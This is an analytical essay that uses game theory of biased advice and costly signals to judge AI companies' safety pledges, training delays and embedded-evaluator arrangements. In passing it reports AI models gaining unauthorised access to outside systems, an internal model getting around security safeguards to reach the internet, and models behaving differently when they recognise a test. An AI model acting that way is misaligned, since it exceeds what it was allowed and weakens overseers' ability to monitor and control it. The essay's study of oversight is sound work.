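Suppose a government must decide how strict an AI safety rule should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. A company knows how strict the danger requires it to be, but the government knows only that every value on the scale is equally likely. The government wants the rule to match the required strictness, while the company wants it stricter by a fixed amount, b, perhaps because strict rules hurt its rivals more. Both sides know b, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and its own ideal.

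The company can't credibly report an exact figure. If the government took its word, a company that knew 0.5 was right would say 0.5 + b to get the rule it preferred. Vaguer advice can be honest, because a company that can only say "mild" or "strict" may get a rule far stricter than even it wants if it exaggerates. Crawford and Sobel showed that the greatest number of distinct messages is the smallest whole number at or above

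−1/2 + 1/2·√(1 + 2/b)

If b is 0.1, the expression comes to about 1.79, so the company can send two messages. The cut-off between them follows from the company's incentives:

1. Call the cut-off c. When the company says "mild", the government infers that the required strictness lies between 0 and c, and chooses the midpoint, c/2. When the company says "strict", the government chooses (1 + c)/2.
2. A company exactly at the cut-off wants a rule of c + 0.1. It must like the two choices equally, so c + 0.1 has to lie halfway between them, at (1 + 2c)/4.
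3. Solving this gives c = 0.3. The government therefore chooses 0.15 or 0.65.

The table shows how quickly the advice loses value as the bias grows. The last two columns give the average distance between the rule and the strictness the danger requires.

| Bias (b) | Distinct messages | Average error with advice | Error if the company writes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.047 | 0.01 |
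| 0.05 | 3 | 0.103 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.145 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At a bias of 0.25 or more, the company would say "strict" whatever it knew, so the government would learn nothing and choose 0.5, as it would without advice.

In the last column, with a bias of 0.1, a government would do better by enacting the company's own text than by listening and then deciding for itself, because the text uses everything the company knows. Wouter Dessein made this argument for delegating decisions to slightly biased experts in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). The argument depends on knowing that the bias is small. If the company's real bias were 0.4, enacting its text would produce a larger error than ignoring the company.

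### What the model leaves out

Governments often don't know whether a company wants rules that are too strict or too loose. Karpf thinks Anthropic gains from regulation that its rivals would find harder to meet, while critics of Anthropic's October draft thought the company wanted weak rules to protect itself. Suppose a government thinks a company is equally likely to want a rule 0.25 stricter or 0.25 looser than necessary. The company can still send two useful messages, and the government responds by setting the rule at about 0.31 for one and 0.69 for the other. If the government knew the direction of the bias, it would learn nothing from the company. Ming Li and Kristóf Madarász found in a 2008 paper that disclosing an expert's bias can make the decision-maker worse off for this kind of reason. However, a real government doesn't know the size of the bias or the odds of each direction.

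A real rule also has many clauses, and a company may want one stricter and another looser. Anthropic's October draft required outside evaluation but set a high threshold for suspending a model. A government might reasonably trust the company's advice on one of these clauses and not the other.

Crawford and Sobel also assume that the expert knows the right answer. Amodei's warning about a more capable swarm of AI agents was a forecast, so it could be sincere but wrong. Their expert also gives advice only once, whereas AI companies advise the same governments repeatedly and have a reputation to lose.

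### Advice against the speaker's interest

In the example with a bias of 0.1, "mild" narrows the required strictness to a range 0.3 wide, while "strict" leaves a range 0.7 wide. The company's advice is more informative when it goes against the company's bias. Randall Calvert's *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) makes the related argument that a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one because a recommendation against the bias is so persuasive.

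Suppose a company that favours regulation recommends it in 90 percent of cases where it is needed and 60 percent of cases where it is not. If a government initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that regulation is needed, the company's recommendation should raise that estimate to only 60 percent. If the company advises against regulation, the estimate should fall to 20 percent.

This reasoning works only if the listener knows the speaker's interest. A call for slower AI development from Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, would be strong evidence of danger. His opposition is weak evidence of safety, because people would expect it from a chip seller anyway. Amodei's warnings fall in between, since his proposals could reduce Anthropic's sales but could also hurt its competitors.

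A company's admissions about its own failures are easier to interpret. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Competitors, regulators and anyone who might sue can use such a disclosure against the company, so there is little reason to suspect that Anthropic invented it, though it could have left something out.

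### Experts with opposed interests

A government can also ask a second expert. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001) shows that this helps if the two experts are biased in opposite directions. If a company that wants strict rules exaggerates the danger, one that wants loose rules has a reason to correct it. The first company expects this and exaggerates less. If the two experts can rebut each other, the government may learn the exact answer. But if both are biased in the same direction, consulting the second adds nothing.

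Krishna and Morgan assume that both experts know the truth. Anthropic and Meta seem suitably opposed, since they asked for very different rules on releasing models, but neither can inspect the other's unreleased models. Meta could therefore challenge Anthropic's reasoning but not its internal evidence.

The two companies also share some interests. Neither wants governments to ban frontier AI or move its development to a public laboratory, so a government learns little from their agreement on such questions. For the same reason, the signatures of six company leaders on the White House accord are not six independent pieces of evidence that voluntary controls are enough. A foreign government would learn more by also asking Chinese developers, smaller companies such as Cohere and researchers with no stake in the industry.

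### Costly and checkable claims

A costly signal can make a claim believable when words alone cannot. It is an action that someone who did not mean the claim would lose too much by taking. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) used education as the example. A degree can show employers that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find the degree harder to complete.

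The signal therefore works only if it costs a careful company less than a careless one. Suppose that a reputation for caution is worth $2 billion to an AI company. If a delay costs a careful company $1 billion and a careless one $3 billion, only the careful company will delay. If it costs each of them $1 billion, both will delay, and nobody can tell them apart. A delay could cost a careful company less because it would use the time for safety work that it wanted to do anyway.

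James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for a state to make its signals credible. It can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands by making a public threat that would embarrass its leaders if they backed down. Tying hands works only if someone would notice and punish a retreat, so a pledge with no checks, like the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, binds its signatories only weakly.

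Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins conclude more generally in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) that listeners can trust a speaker who does not share their interests if someone is likely to check the claim, if lying carries a penalty, or if the speaker visibly spends money or effort to make the claim. So to judge a company's sacrifice, a government needs to know what the company gave up, whether the company can reverse the sacrifice, and who can check it.

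### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei said Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment, or how well the model's behaviour fits human values and intentions. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision. Reuters reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

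Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The financial cost is less clear, since Anthropic could use the same chips for something else. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the time refining them, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, including moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work. Investors did not seem to expect a large loss. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news.

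The delay is a sunk cost because Anthropic cannot recover the six weeks, though it could try to catch up by training faster later. Outsiders cannot see when a training run begins, but employees can, and evaluators inside the company might. METR's published reviews of Anthropic predate the announcement and do not confirm the delay.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had already paused training on some unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after two incidents disclosed in late July. A careless company might also stop after an embarrassing incident to limit the damage to itself, so the November delay is stronger evidence of Anthropic's general caution.

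*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Such a pause would reduce revenue more directly than a delay in training, and it would be easier to check because customers would notice a new release.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving future models' capabilities for the first 14 days after training it. If Anthropic finished such a model every three months, this rule would keep its newest model out of that research about 15 percent of the time. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for the law would keep it out 66 to 99 percent of the time.

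In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the promise hopelessly small. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would follow once AI began improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add a year to a year and a half.

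The gap between 14 and 60 days is consistent with Amodei being sincere. A law would delay competitors too, so a company can sincerely want everyone to wait 90 days while being willing to wait only 14 by itself. But the 14 days show only how much the company will give up alone. Supporting the longer wait has not yet required it to give up anything, because no law has imposed one.

The wait is also easy to reverse. Anthropic calls it an experiment, and Amodei said the company might lengthen it, but it could just as easily drop it. To check compliance, someone would need records of which models Anthropic's researchers used and for what. Even with those records, people could still dispute whether Anthropic had complied with the wording, because some safety research also makes models more capable.

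### OpenAI's September delay

According to Lotz, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

This delay is weaker evidence of caution than Anthropic's in November. OpenAI already faced scrutiny over the break-in at Hugging Face, and training a more capable model before fixing the safeguards could have caused another incident, so self-interest alone might have made it stop. But OpenAI gave a reason that reflected badly on itself, which makes the explanation more believable.

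OpenAI could not recover the lost time either, but it could decide for itself when the problem was solved and training could resume. It did not announce its agreements with embedded assessors until November, so the assessors were not there to check that decision in September.

### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. The safety lab Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company is using it, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently.

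Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for the non-profit METR. OpenAI set out its own terms a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff; SecureBio and Accenture, with less access | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | An agreed scope for each assessor |
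| Duration | Ongoing | Pilots, such as four months for Apollo Research and six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the working arrangements, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) confirms that Anthropic cannot block METR's reports.

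The embedded assessments at OpenAI vary in scope. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower task, reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

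In September, Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and thinks the pilot may satisfy the White House accord, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge. So OpenAI's promise has already lost some of its value as a signal, and outsiders could tell that the pilot fell short because the assessors published their terms.

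A redacted report can still be useful if readers know how much they must take on trust. METR can disclose whether Anthropic removed anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the removed material. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

Some evidence suggests that outside access changes what a company finds. After disclosing the three incidents in July, Anthropic gathered more transcripts of its models' work to share with METR. It discovered that its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set in which models also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself,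 but might have missed it if it had not been preparing transcripts for METR.

### What METR could not confirm

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Two of its eight main claims were that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour was very unlikely and that Anthropic would probably limit the harm from known problems.

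Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. If they are right, the reassurance will weaken as models improve.

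Reviewers of Anthropic's report could not confirm that the models were free of dangerous misalignment, and called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling it out. They also were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government that read only the public version would therefore have overrated that monitoring.

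METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had agreed to do it before the new terms, so Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. Anthropic's decision to allow such criticism to be published is a modest signal in its favour, although a veto might have leaked and looked worse.

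METR had much more access for its next assessment, which covered AI that speeds up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

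METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In an earlier report on the same subject, METR concluded that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

### Could a foreign government rely on them?

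*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

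Anthropic's new terms address part of this criticism, since the company gave up its veto a month after Gyges wrote. METR also took no payment from Anthropic for the 11-week assessment, though it received free use of the company's models. But Anthropic still chose the evaluator, and no law requires it to keep the arrangement.

Calvert's reasoning suggests that, in the meantime, a foreign government should give METR's criticisms of Anthropic more weight than its agreement that the risk was low. If friendship or the wish to keep its access biases METR at all, the bias probably favours Anthropic. A government could therefore rely on METR's finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate without accepting its overall judgement.

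METR's reassurance is harder to rely on, especially where the evidence is secret. A French or Brazilian official cannot see what Anthropic redacted, though American officials may be able to obtain it. China's government would have even less reason to accept the word of an American non-profit that an American company had chosen, just as the US government would hardly accept a safety report on Alibaba's models from evaluators Alibaba had picked.

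Some governments can check for themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and reported an incident of its own. Few countries have such an institute, and testing a model does not show whether a company keeps a promise about its internal research.

An evaluator that worked with several companies would depend less on any one of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In June, Amodei asked governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they had enough money and access.

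Foreign governments would also need some say in choosing the evaluators. The International Atomic Energy Agency proposes its own inspectors, and a state can object to individuals but cannot pick the team. An AI agreement could work similarly, and evaluators from several countries could show participating governments redacted evidence in confidence. Companies would worry about leaks, and the United States might not let foreign nationals see its most capable models. A smaller task would be easier to accept. To verify a training delay or a 14-day wait, evaluators would need records of when training began and how researchers used each model, but not the models' weights.
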